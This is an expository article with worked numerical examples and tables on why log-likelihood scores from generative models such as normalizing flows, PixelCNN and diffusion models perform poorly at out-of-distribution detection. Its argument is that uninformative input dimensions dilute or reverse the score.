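# Why likelihood-based out-of-distribution detection fails when most input dimensions carry no class information

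## Likelihood as a test for unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. One method is to fit a generative model, a model of which inputs are common and which are rare, to the training data. Each new input then gets a log-likelihood, the logarithm of its probability (or density, for continuous data) under the generative model, and a low value suggests that the input is unfamiliar. The method is appealing largely because it needs no class labels or examples of unfamiliar data, but it often works badly on images and gene sequences. One explanation is that the log-likelihood adds up contributions from every dimension of the input, such as each pixel value or DNA letter, and most dimensions have little to do with the input's class.

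### Why a classifier needs a warning

A classifier with K classes turns an input x into K probabilities that sum to one, with no option for "none of these". This design assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei et al., 2021) calls the closed-set assumption. Suppose a network trained to recognize only cats and dogs receives a photograph of a truck and produces raw scores of 4 for cat and 1 for dog. The final step is usually a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, giving 0.95 for cat and 0.05 for dog. Only the difference between the scores matters, so raw scores of −96 and −99 would give the same probabilities.

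Bayes' theorem shows where the information goes. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, writes the probability of class C_k as

P(C_k | x) = p(x | C_k) P(C_k) / p(x),

where p(x | C_k) is the density of inputs within the class, P(C_k) is how common the class is, and p(x) is the density of the input over all K classes together. Take an input that is a million times rarer than usual under every class. The numerator and the denominator shrink by the same factor, and the class probabilities stay where they were. The division by p(x) removes the one quantity that would have marked the input as strange.

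Bishop also describes a "reject option", which declines to classify an input when its largest class probability falls below a threshold. This catches inputs in regions where the known classes overlap, such as a medical scan that could show either a tumour or normal tissue. It does not catch the truck, whose largest class probability is 0.95. The check has some value against unfamiliar inputs because their largest class probabilities tend to be lower than those of familiar ones, but this is not guaranteed.

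In some applications, most inputs may be unfamiliar. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) considers classifiers that identify bacteria from DNA sequences, a step in diagnosing infections such as sepsis. The paper cites estimates that 60 to 80% of genomic sequences belong to undiscovered bacteria. A classifier trained on known bacteria would assign each of these sequences to a known class, possibly with high confidence.

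### Bishop's threshold rule

The proposal to use p(x) itself as the warning goes back to *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994), which named novel inputs as an important source of error for networks in routine use. The paper related the reliability of a network's outputs to a quantitative measure of the input's novelty, and used the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines as its test case. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2018) summarises the rule that later researchers took from it: fit a density model to the training inputs, and refuse to make a prediction for any x with a sufficiently low density, because the classifier probably saw too few examples in that region to be reliable there.

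*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) defines an input as familiar if p(x) > λ and as an outlier if p(x) ≤ λ, with λ set so that the familiar region holds a chosen share of the probability, say 95%. In practice, one can compute log-likelihoods for familiar inputs held out from training and set the threshold at their 5th percentile. By design, this threshold wrongly flags one familiar input in twenty. The share of unfamiliar inputs it flags depends on what those inputs are like, which one cannot learn from the training data.

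Keeping 95% of the probability does not determine which values to keep, as Le Lan and Dinh point out. For a standard normal distribution, Bishop's rule keeps the values between −1.96 and 1.96 and flags the two tails. Another rule could keep both tails and flag a narrow band around zero, roughly from −0.06 to 0.06, which also holds 5% of the probability. Choosing to flag the tails requires the extra assumption that unfamiliar inputs fall where the density is low.

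If the density of the unfamiliar data, p_novel(x), were known, the best test at any given false-alarm rate would threshold the ratio p_data(x) / p_novel(x). *Novelty Detection with GAN* (2018) applies this standard result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to the detection of unfamiliar inputs. When p_novel is the same everywhere, the ratio ranks inputs in the same order as p_data alone, so Bishop's rule is optimal. Real unfamiliar inputs are far from uniform. For example, photographs of house numbers given to a model of animal photographs still have smooth surfaces and edges, and they occupy a tiny fraction of the space of all possible pixel arrays.

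### How a model computes the log-likelihood

Autoregressive models make the sum over dimensions explicit. They put the dimensions x_1, …, x_D in a fixed order and predict each one from those before it. By the chain rule of probability, the log-likelihood of the whole input is

log p(x) = Σ_d log p(x_d | x_1, …, x_{d−1}).

*Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) describes PixelRNN and PixelCNN, which predict an image one pixel at a time, row by row. Within each pixel, they predict the red value first, then green given red, then blue given both. Each prediction assigns a probability to each of the 256 possible values. Ren and colleagues do the same with DNA, where each prediction has only four options (A, C, G and T).

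For example, a model might assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to the actual values of the three pixels in a black-or-white image. The probability of the image is their product, 0.36. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69, which sum to −1.02. The third pixel, which the model could not predict at all, contributes about two thirds of the total.

A normalizing flow takes another route. It is an invertible network f that maps an input x to a latent code z = f(x) of the same size, and its training makes the codes of the training data look like simple Gaussian noise. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, give its log-likelihood as

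log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|.

The first term is the log density of the code under the Gaussian. The second is the log-determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of f, and it corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x. For example, in one dimension, let f(x) = x/2. At x = 0 the code is 0, whose log density under a standard Gaussian is −0.92. The derivative is 1/2, whose logarithm is −0.69, so the log-likelihood is −0.92 − 0.69 = −1.61. This is the log density at zero of a Gaussian with standard deviation 2.

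Computing a general determinant is too slow with thousands of dimensions, so RealNVP uses layers that avoid it. Each layer copies one part of the input unchanged and uses it to compute how to scale and shift the rest. The Jacobian is then triangular, so its log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scaling factors. Glow, a later flow that appears in many OOD experiments, builds on the same layers.

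Variational autoencoders also use latent codes, but without an invertible map. Their training maximizes a lower bound on the log-likelihood because computing the exact value would require summing over all possible codes. Diffusion models generate data by removing noise step by step. *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025) derives a deterministic version of this process, a differential equation that can be used to compute the model's exact likelihood. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) instead evaluates its models with lower bounds.

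Flows and other models of continuous data assign densities, which can exceed one, rather than probabilities. Because pixel values are whole numbers, a density model could put ever narrower spikes on them and reach an arbitrarily high likelihood without learning anything useful. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) explains the usual fix, which is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. The average log density of the noisy image then never exceeds the log-probability that a matching discrete model gives to the original, so the two kinds of model can be compared.

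### Nats, bits and bits per dimension

A log-likelihood is in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. The three-pixel image above has a log-likelihood of −1.02 nats, or −1.47 bits. Bits per dimension is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of dimensions, here 1.47 / 3 = 0.49. Because the log-likelihood is negated, a lower figure means a more likely input.

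Bits per dimension is the average number of bits that an ideal lossless compression scheme built on the model would need to store each dimension. A model that gives all 256 pixel values equal probability scores 8 bits per dimension. A colour image from the CIFAR-10 collection has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 dimensions. Van den Oord and colleagues reached 3.00 bits per dimension on such images, which is 9,216 bits, or 1,152 bytes, per image, compared with 3,072 bytes uncompressed. Newer models do better. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports actual compression of CIFAR-10 to 2.37 bits per dimension, compared with 4.14 for the conventional image format FLIF.

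A small difference in bits per dimension can be a large difference in total log-likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so a gap of 0.1 bits per dimension between two images adds up to 307 bits, or 213 nats, and one image is about 2^307 times as probable as the other under the model.

Published likelihood figures also depend on conventions such as pixel scaling. *StAD* (2026), which computes likelihoods for diffusion models, rescales pixel values to the range from −1 to 1, so each of the 256 original values occupies an interval of width 2/256, or 2^−7. Converting the density into a probability multiplies it by this width for every dimension, which adds 7 to the reported bits per dimension.

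Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of dimensions does not affect detection when all inputs have the same size, because it divides every score by the same constant. When sizes differ, it can change which input ranks as more likely. An input with 784 dimensions at 2 bits each has a total negative log-likelihood of 1,568 bits, and one with 3,072 dimensions at 1 bit each has a total of 3,072 bits, so the first is more likely in total but less likely per dimension. Researchers mostly avoid this problem by resizing all images to one size, as *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) does with 32 × 32 colour images.

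Resizing itself affects likelihood, though. Van den Oord and colleagues measured 3.86 bits per dimension on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32, well above their CIFAR-10 figure. They attributed this to ImageNet's greater variety and to the shrinking method, which probably left its images less blurry than CIFAR-10's and so made neighbouring pixels harder to predict from each other.

### AUROC and the image sets

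Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to evaluate a score without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input. Suppose three in-distribution inputs have log-likelihoods of −100, −110 and −130, and three OOD inputs have −105, −120 and −140. The in-distribution input scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. If the two groups' values were swapped, the AUROC would be 0.33. A value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank OOD inputs above in-distribution ones.

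Ren and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.626 when they scored DNA sequences from known and unknown bacteria by log-likelihood, and they considered log-likelihood unsuitable for detection. Even a high AUROC leaves errors. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) used the uncertainty of a classifier trained on handwritten digits to distinguish digits from pictures of clothing. The AUROC was 0.97, but the classifier still assigned very low uncertainty to some of the clothing.

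Most image experiments draw on a handful of public collections.

| Image set | Content | Usual size | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28 × 28, grey | 784 |
| FashionMNIST | items of clothing | 28 × 28, grey | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | objects, animals and scenes, 100 classes | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 |
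| SVHN | house numbers photographed from the street | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 |
| CelebA | faces of celebrities | 64 × 64, colour, after cropping | 12,288 |

CelebA images are originally larger than SVHN images, and different studies use them at different sizes. Dinh and colleagues cropped them to 148 × 148 pixels, then shrank them to 64 × 64. Comparing CelebA with SVHN requires resizing the images to a common size.

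A typical experiment trains a model on one dataset and treats another as OOD. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD because it contains similar small photographs of different things. SVHN is far-OOD because its images differ in overall appearance too. Nalisnick and colleagues found that deep generative models trained on CIFAR-10 give higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images, even though Valdenegro-Toro describes far-OOD inputs as very easy to detect.

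### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Ren and colleagues call an input OOD when its class does not appear in the training data. Valdenegro-Toro uses a wider definition that includes any input that differs enough from the training set. A training set of cats and dogs covers only particular breeds, backgrounds, poses and lighting. Under this definition, a dog of a missing breed is OOD, as is a drawing of a dog when all the training images were photographs.

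The two definitions give different answers for a horse photographed in a living room when every horse in the training data stood on grass. Flagging the image is a mistake if the purpose is to find new classes, because horse is a known class, but it is correct if the purpose is to find any change of source. It is possibly useful too, since a classifier that has only seen horses on grass may well get this one wrong. Similarly, a test for new species should not flag a DNA sequence from a known bacterium because its overall mix of letters is unusual, but a laboratory worried about contamination from the patient's own DNA may want to know about that mix.

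Common OOD benchmarks do not separate changes in class from other changes in the images. Salehi and colleagues describe how research in the related field of open-set recognition holds out some classes of one dataset and tests on those, whereas OOD experiments typically use a different dataset. Switching from CIFAR-10 to SVHN changes the classes, but also the colours, the backgrounds and the amount of detail, so a good AUROC on that pair does not show which of these changes the detector picked up.

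Whether a dimension is uninformative depends on what the detector is meant to detect. In a photograph of a horse, the background pixels carry little or no information about whether the animal belongs to a known class, but they may be the best evidence that the photograph came from a new source. A density model fitted to x alone is trained without reference to either goal, so its log-likelihood counts those pixels at full weight in both cases.

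## How uninformative dimensions weaken or reverse the score

An input's log-likelihood sums contributions from all its pixels, including background pixels that carry no class information. If these background pixels vary at random in the same way in familiar and unfamiliar inputs, they add noise that makes the difference between the two groups' log-likelihoods harder to detect. If they also differ systematically between the groups, they can make the unfamiliar inputs score higher.

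### Informative and shared dimensions

Let y be the class of an input and x_<d the dimensions before x_d. A dimension is shared if p(x_d | x_<d, y) is the same for every class y, and informative if it depends on y. The comparison between two classes a and b then involves only the informative dimensions:

log p(x | a) − log p(x | b) = Σ_{informative d} [log p(x_d | x_<d, a) − log p(x_d | x_<d, b)].

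A shared dimension adds the same number to both log-likelihoods, so it drops out of the subtraction. Bishop's threshold rule subtracts nothing. Its score is

log p(x) = L_informative(x) + L_shared(x),

where each part is the sum of log p(x_d | x_<d) over the dimensions of that kind. Ren and colleagues use a similar split into "semantic" and "background" parts.

The definition conditions on earlier dimensions because several dimensions can carry class information jointly even when none carries it alone. *All-relevant feature selection using multidimensional filters with exhaustive search* (2017) uses a test problem in which the class depends on the sign of the product of three variables. The variables are informative only when all three are analysed together. An autoregressive model would treat the first two as shared and the third as informative, whatever order it read them in. Images are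 often similar, since a horse can be recognised only from many pixels together.

Shared dimensions can still lower the likelihoods of one class more than others. Suppose the first pixel of a photograph shows whether it is night, night photographs are grainier, and one class appears mostly at night. Given the first pixel, the later pixels follow the same distribution in every class, so they are shared. Images from the mostly nighttime class are still grainier on average, so they tend to have lower likelihoods. *Anomaly Detection in Presence of Irrelevant Features* (2023), which studies particle-collision data, excludes such cases by requiring irrelevant features to be independent of the relevant ones and to have the same distribution in the signal and the background.

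### A worked example

A made-up example has 3,010 dimensions, close to the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image. In the familiar data, every dimension is an independent standard normal variable. In the OOD data, 3,000 dimensions follow the same distribution, but the 10 informative ones have a mean of 2 instead of 0. The model's density exactly matches that of the familiar data, so its log-likelihood is −½ Σ x_d² plus a constant.

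A shift of 2 raises the average of x_d² from 1 to 5, which lowers the expected log-likelihood by 2 nats per informative dimension, or 20 nats in all. Each shared term, −x_d²/2, has a variance of 1/2, so the sum of 3,000 of them has a standard deviation of √(3,000/2), or about 39 nats, which is about twice the drop caused by the shift.

The log-likelihood of a random familiar input exceeds that of a random OOD input by 20 nats on average. The variance of this difference is 3,050, of which the shared dimensions contribute 1,500 for each input and the informative dimensions contribute 50 for both inputs together. The standard deviation is therefore about 55 nats, and the AUROC is Φ(20/55) = 0.64, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With the informative dimensions alone, the AUROC is above 0.99. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs, the full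 log-likelihood catches about 13% of OOD inputs, while the log-likelihood of the informative dimensions alone catches more than 99%.

The data still contain the signal needed to detect OOD inputs. The ratio of the familiar density to the OOD density would keep an AUROC above 0.999 no matter how many shared dimensions there were, because those dimensions cancel in the ratio.

Some of the loss can occur without any shared dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-dimensional example in which the familiar data have mean 0, the OOD data have mean 2, and both have variance 1. Scoring with the true density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 0.86, because familiar values far below zero get low scores even though the OOD data lie mostly above zero. If the model's mean is moved towards minus infinity, the model fits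 the data terribly, but the AUROC rises to 0.92, the best possible, because the score now ranks low values above high ones.

Correlation between the terms of the log-likelihood makes dilution worse. Nearly every pixel is hard to predict in a photograph of foliage and easy to predict in one of clear sky, so the terms rise and fall together. If each pair of shared terms in the example has a correlation of just 0.01, the variance of their sum becomes 1,500 × (1 + 2,999 × 0.01), or about 46,500. The standard deviation rises from 39 to 216 nats, and the AUROC falls to 0.53. A correlation this small would arise if the typical size of the prediction errors varied by only about 7% from image to image and the model adjusted to each image's level.

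### When more dimensions hurt

The score in the example is a sum of squares, the statistic used in the chi-square test. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) shows that whether this test works depends on the sum of the squared shifts divided by the square root of the number of dimensions, p. As p grows, the test becomes useless if this ratio tends to zero and reliable if it tends to infinity. In the example the ratio is 40/√3,010, or 0.73.

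The same paper also defends the sum, because the chi-square test has the best worst-case power when only the total size of the squared shifts is known, and not where they lie. It does badly when only a few dimensions shift, roughly fewer than √p, which is 55 here. If a single dimension shifts, the sum can detect it only when the shift is of order p^(1/4), about 7, while a test based on the largest value can detect a shift of about √(2 log p), or 4. If ten of 3,010 dimensions shift, and the theory's large-p formula is applied at this size, the limit for any test is a shift of about 1.8, so a shift of 2 is barely above it. Replacing the sum with a better test would therefore bring limited improvement without some knowledge of which dimensions to examine.

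Extra dimensions help if enough of them carry signal. In *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) found that an artificial outlier placed two standard deviations from the mean in every dimension stood out more as the number of dimensions grew. They concluded that irrelevant attributes can mask outliers, but that high dimension is not the main problem in itself. In the Gaussian example, having ten times as many informative and uninformative dimensions would raise the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.87.

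A few irrelevant dimensions do limited harm. The ADBench benchmark includes a test that adds pure noise features to real datasets. According to *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026), unsupervised detectors lost up to about 10% of AUROC when the noise increased the number of features by half. By comparison, the Gaussian example has 300 shared dimensions for every informative one.

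Removing the shared dimensions would solve the problem, but this requires knowing which they are. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (Emmott, Das and colleagues, 2015) argues that irrelevant features are a greater problem for anomaly detection than for supervised learning. Supervised methods can use labels to find the features that matter. Without labels, a user can define what counts as an anomaly only by choosing the features. The right choice also depends on the OOD data. When Li and colleagues selected the 32 directions in a classifier's features that best revealed one OOD dataset, detection of others got worse.

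### From dilution to reversal

Pure noise pulls the AUROC towards 0.5 but not below it, because if the shared part of the score has the same distribution in both groups, it is higher for the OOD input as often as for the familiar one. Staying at or above 0.5 also requires the noise to be independent of the informative part, and the familiar inputs to have the higher informative score at every percentile, as they do in the example. Under these conditions, the AUROC can fall below 0.5 only if the shared dimensions differ systematically between the two datasets.

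A shared dimension carries no information about class, but its distribution can still differ between datasets. For example, a photograph's smoothness may not help identify its CIFAR-10 class, yet photographs of house numbers may be smoother on average than CIFAR-10 photographs.

Suppose the shared dimensions of the OOD data have variance 0.9 instead of 1. The average of x_d²/2 then falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so each shared dimension adds 0.05 nats to the OOD score, or 150 nats over 3,000 dimensions. After subtracting the 20-nat penalty from the informative dimensions, OOD inputs score 130 nats higher on average than in-distribution inputs, and the AUROC is below 0.01. A variance reduction of only 1.3% would cancel the 20-nat penalty. Better training could not fix this, because the model already fits the in-distribution data perfectly.

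Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, prove a general version for Gaussians with the same variance in each of d dimensions. Let the familiar data have mean μ_P and variance σ_P², and the OOD data μ_Q and σ_Q². Under a perfect model, the OOD data have the higher average log-likelihood if

‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² < d (σ_P² − σ_Q²).

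The left side is the squared distance between the means, which is 40 in the example. The right side is the variance gap times the number of dimensions. Only the 3,000 shared dimensions change variance in the example, so the right side is 3,000 × 0.1 = 300. The paper builds on *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021), which attributes reversal to differences in entropy, or randomness, between datasets. Kim and colleagues add that when all dimensions are independent and identically distributed, the OOD data's lead grows in proportion to d.

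Random variation in independent dimensions grows only with the square root of their number, so the score reverses quickly as dimensions are added. The table gives the AUROC in the Gaussian example for different numbers of shared dimensions, with the 10 informative dimensions unchanged.

| Shared dimensions | Same distribution, independent | Same distribution, terms correlated at 0.01 | Independent, OOD variance 0.9 |
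|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | > 0.99 | > 0.99 | > 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 3,000 | 0.64 | 0.53 | < 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.58 | 0.51 | < 0.01 |

In the last column, the AUROC crosses 0.5 at about 400 shared dimensions, where the gain in the shared part cancels the penalty in the informative part. An AUROC near 0.5 can therefore result from two systematic effects cancelling each other, as well as from noise.

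Ren and colleagues report values typical of both effects. Their AUROC of 0.626 for bacterial DNA could result from dilution, although differences in the overall mix of DNA letters also affect those likelihoods. In their image experiments, the AUROC was 0.09 for a FashionMNIST model tested on MNIST and 0.095 for a CIFAR-10 model tested on SVHN, which is too low for noise in the shared dimensions to explain.

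### Experiments that change the shared dimensions

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with shrunken greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, leaving the class information unchanged. They then trained flows that could also classify the digits. Accuracy was 98%, compared with 99% on plain MNIST, but the negative log-likelihood was 4.58 bits per dimension instead of 1.10.

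They then blended pairs of images from different classes. On plain MNIST, the blends had much lower likelihoods than real digits, as they should. With photographic backgrounds, the model failed as it did on CIFAR-10, where blends were on average slightly more likely than real images. The variance argument may explain this, because an equal blend of two unrelated backgrounds has about half the variance of either. The experiment is evidence about reversal more than dilution, and it tested blends rather than a new class of digit.

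Kim and colleagues trained RealNVP models on images reduced to varying numbers of roughly independent components, from 30 to 1,024.

| Familiar data / OOD data | AUROC, 1,024 components | AUROC, 30 components |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-100 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

With fewer components, both the reversals and the advantage of familiar SVHN images over CIFAR-100 became weaker. The theory predicts this if each dimension slightly increases the lead of whichever dataset is ahead. The near-OOD pair in the last row stayed close to chance. Discarding components also discards any information they carried, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the number of dimensions.

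Reversal should be rare in data with few dimensions, and the same study supports this. On 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 features, the likelihood of a normalizing flow gave an average AUROC of 0.86, the best of 14 methods. It fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, where most of the other methods did too. Low dimension may not be the only reason, since features in tables are also less correlated than neighbouring pixels. Kim and colleagues attribute the result to both differences.

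One of their experiments resembles dilution but may have another cause. They trained flows on Gaussian data and tested them on Gaussian data with a different mean and the same entropy. As the number of dimensions rose into the thousands, the AUROC drifted towards 0.5, although a perfect model would still give the familiar data a higher average score. The drift disappeared when they changed the network's activation function, and mostly disappeared when they swapped the familiar and OOD data. They do not attribute the drift to high dimension alone, and an imperfect fit by the flow is a plausible cause.

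### When the informative dimensions win

The score can still work with few informative dimensions, because each can add a large penalty. In the Gaussian example, a shift of 4.3 instead of 2 would bring the diluted AUROC back to 0.95. A shift above 5.5 would outweigh the 150 nats that the OOD data gain from their lower variance.

A shift of size Δ in a dimension with variance σ² lowers the log-likelihood by Δ²/(2σ²) nats on average, so it matters most where the familiar data vary least. If the ten informative dimensions had variance 0.01, a shift of 2 in each would lower it by 2,000 nats in total. In the extreme case, the familiar data always satisfy some rule. If the product in the three-variable problem were always negative for familiar data, a perfect model would give any input with a positive product zero probability, and no number of shared dimensions could offset this. Class information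 spread over many pixels could be just as decisive, but only if the model learned the rule.

*Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, notes that likelihood-based training is sensitive to the directions with the smallest variance. If these directions dominate the likelihood and the OOD data lie closer to the peak of the density along them, the OOD data can score higher than the training data.

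In images, the variance that matters is what remains after the model predicts a pixel from its neighbours. Nalisnick and colleagues had proposed an explanation based on raw pixel variance: SVHN scores higher under a CIFAR-10 model because its pixel values have a similar mean and a smaller spread. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) tested this by adding slight noise to SVHN images. Their pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, yet their likelihoods under a Glow model fell below those of CIFAR-10. Raw variance cannot explain this drop, but prediction error might. If neighbouring pixels predict a pixel with an error variance of 0.0001, the 0.00004 added by the noise raises that variance by 40%. Over 3,072 dimensions, the extra error would lower the log-likelihood by about 600 nats.

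## How little of an image's likelihood concerns its class

The Gaussian example above assumed that 10 of its 3,010 dimensions were informative. Nobody can count the informative dimensions of a photograph this way, because many pixels may each carry a little class information. But information theory limits how much all the pixels together can reveal about the class, and for common image collections that limit is a tiny fraction of the log-likelihood.

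### The log C bound

The entropy of a class label, H(Y), is the average number of bits it takes to record the label. It is highest when all C classes are equally common, and then equals log₂ C. The mutual information between an image X and its label Y is the amount by which seeing the image reduces this entropy:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂ C.

An image cannot remove more uncertainty about its label than existed beforehand, which is 3.32 bits for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. At 3.46 bits per dimension, a typical figure for a flow, a CIFAR-10 image takes about 10,600 bits, so at most 0.03% of this is information about the class. A better model that reaches 2.37 bits per dimension takes about 7,300 bits, which raises the maximum share only to 0.05%.

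The chain rule splits the mutual information over dimensions in the same way as the log-likelihood:

I(X; Y) = Σ_d I(x_d; Y | x_1, …, x_{d−1}).

Shared dimensions contribute nothing to this sum. The total for a CIFAR-10 image cannot exceed 3.32 bits, whether the image has ten informative dimensions that contribute about a third of a bit each or 3,000 that contribute a thousandth of a bit each.

A similar limit holds for every single image. A model with labels computes p(x) as the average of p(x | y) over the classes, so p(x) is at least p(y) p(x | y) for any one class y. It follows that

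log p(x | y) − log p(x) ≤ −log p(y),

which is log C when the classes are equally common. Supplying the correct label can therefore make a CIFAR-10 image at most ten times as likely, a gain of 2.3 nats.

The label's share of an image's information depends on the data. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mutual Information Learned Classifiers*, compare the 3.32 bits of an MNIST label with the 6,272 bits that 784 pixels could hold if every grey value were equally likely. Real digits are far more predictable, and a flow trained by Fetaya and colleagues needed 0.95 bits per dimension for digits padded to 32 × 32 pixels, or about 970 bits per image. The label could make up as much as about 0.3% of this, ten times its largest possible share for CIFAR-10.

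### What a label adds in practice

Van den Oord, Espeholt and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders*, trained a PixelCNN on 32 × 32 ImageNet photographs and gave it each image's label, one of 1,000 classes. They put the value of the label at about 0.003 bits per pixel. This is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, divided by the image's 3,072 colour values, so it is per dimension in the sense used here. Without labels, their model needed 3.83 bits per dimension. They had thought that labels might improve the likelihood significantly but saw no big difference, although the generated pictures looked much better and the classes were clearly distinct.

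Labels can even make the likelihood slightly worse. *PixelCNN++* (Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) reports 2.92 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 without labels and 2.94 with them, and notes that the model with labels was harder to keep from overfitting. The difference of 0.02 bits per dimension amounts to 61 bits per image, about 18 times the most information a label could provide.

Papamakarios, Pavlakou and Murray compared several models with and without labels in *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (2017). On CIFAR-10, labels raised the average log-likelihood of a five-layer RealNVP by 66 nats and lowered that of a ten-layer one by 93. Both changes are much larger than the 2.3 nats that a label can contribute, so they must come from how well each network happened to fit the images.

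Most of the remaining bits describe detail too fine for a viewer to notice. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) split the 3.75 bits per dimension of their CIFAR-10 model into two parts. The first 1.78 bits reproduce the image with a typical error of about one step on the 256-step brightness scale. The other 1.97 bits, about 6,000 per image, correct that imperceptible error.

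A diffusion model removes noise in steps, and the class is settled well before the last steps. Handke, Koulischer and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models*, estimated how uncertainty about the class falls during this process for CIFAR-10. It fell fastest at intermediate noise levels, and the final steps contributed almost nothing. Decisions between very different classes, such as deer and car, came earlier than those between similar ones. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, used a diffusion model to recognise breeds of cats and dogs from a single noise level. Intermediate levels also worked best there, with accuracy highest about halfway between the clean image and pure noise.

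### Why training puts little pressure on a model to learn classes

Most generative models learn by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the network to make the training data as probable as possible. For labelled data, Fetaya and colleagues split the quantity to be minimised into two terms:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y | x).

The first term measures how well the model predicts the image, and the second how well it predicts the label from the image. A model that ignores the class can give each label a probability of 1/C, which adds log C to the loss. On CIFAR-10 this is 3.3 bits in a total of more than 10,000. If a change to the network reduced the loss on the images by 0.01 bits per dimension, or 31 bits in all, training would favour it even if it removed all class information from the model.

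A wrong prediction can also have a higher log loss than a uniform one. A model that gives the true label a probability of one in a million has a log loss of 13.8 nats, six times the loss from treating all ten labels as equally likely.

Theis and colleagues make a related argument about generated images. If a good model is mixed with a bad one so that 99% of the samples are white noise, the mixture still gives every real image at least 1% of its original probability. The log-likelihood therefore falls by at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, while different models of CIFAR-10 can differ by thousands of nats.

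Fetaya and colleagues built a version of Glow whose latent codes follow ten Gaussians, one per class. The model classifies an image by choosing the class under which it is most likely. They compared training by likelihood alone with training that added a classification loss. In the second case they divided the likelihood term by 3,072, so that one nat of classification loss counted as much as 3,072 nats of image likelihood. They repeated the comparison with a PixelCNN++. *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar test on a flow based on RealNVP. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) describes a relative of diffusion models trained by likelihood alone, with the label as an extra input.

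| Model of CIFAR-10 | Training objective | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow with ten Gaussians | likelihood | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Glow with ten Gaussians | likelihood and classification | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| PixelCNN++ | likelihood | 25.5% | 3.05 |
| PixelCNN++ | likelihood and classification | 85.8% | 3.34 |
| RealNVP-based flow | likelihood | 38.3% | 4.81 |
| RealNVP-based flow | likelihood and classification | 89.7% | 5.25 |
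| Score-based model | likelihood | 95.0% | 3.11 |

Bits per dimension are comparable within each of the first three pairs but less so between studies, partly because Fetaya and colleagues added channels of random noise to their inputs.

The extra accuracy lowered the Glow model's log-likelihood by 0.07 bits per dimension, or 215 bits per image. This is about 65 times the most class information an image can contain, so training for likelihood alone favors the less accurate model.

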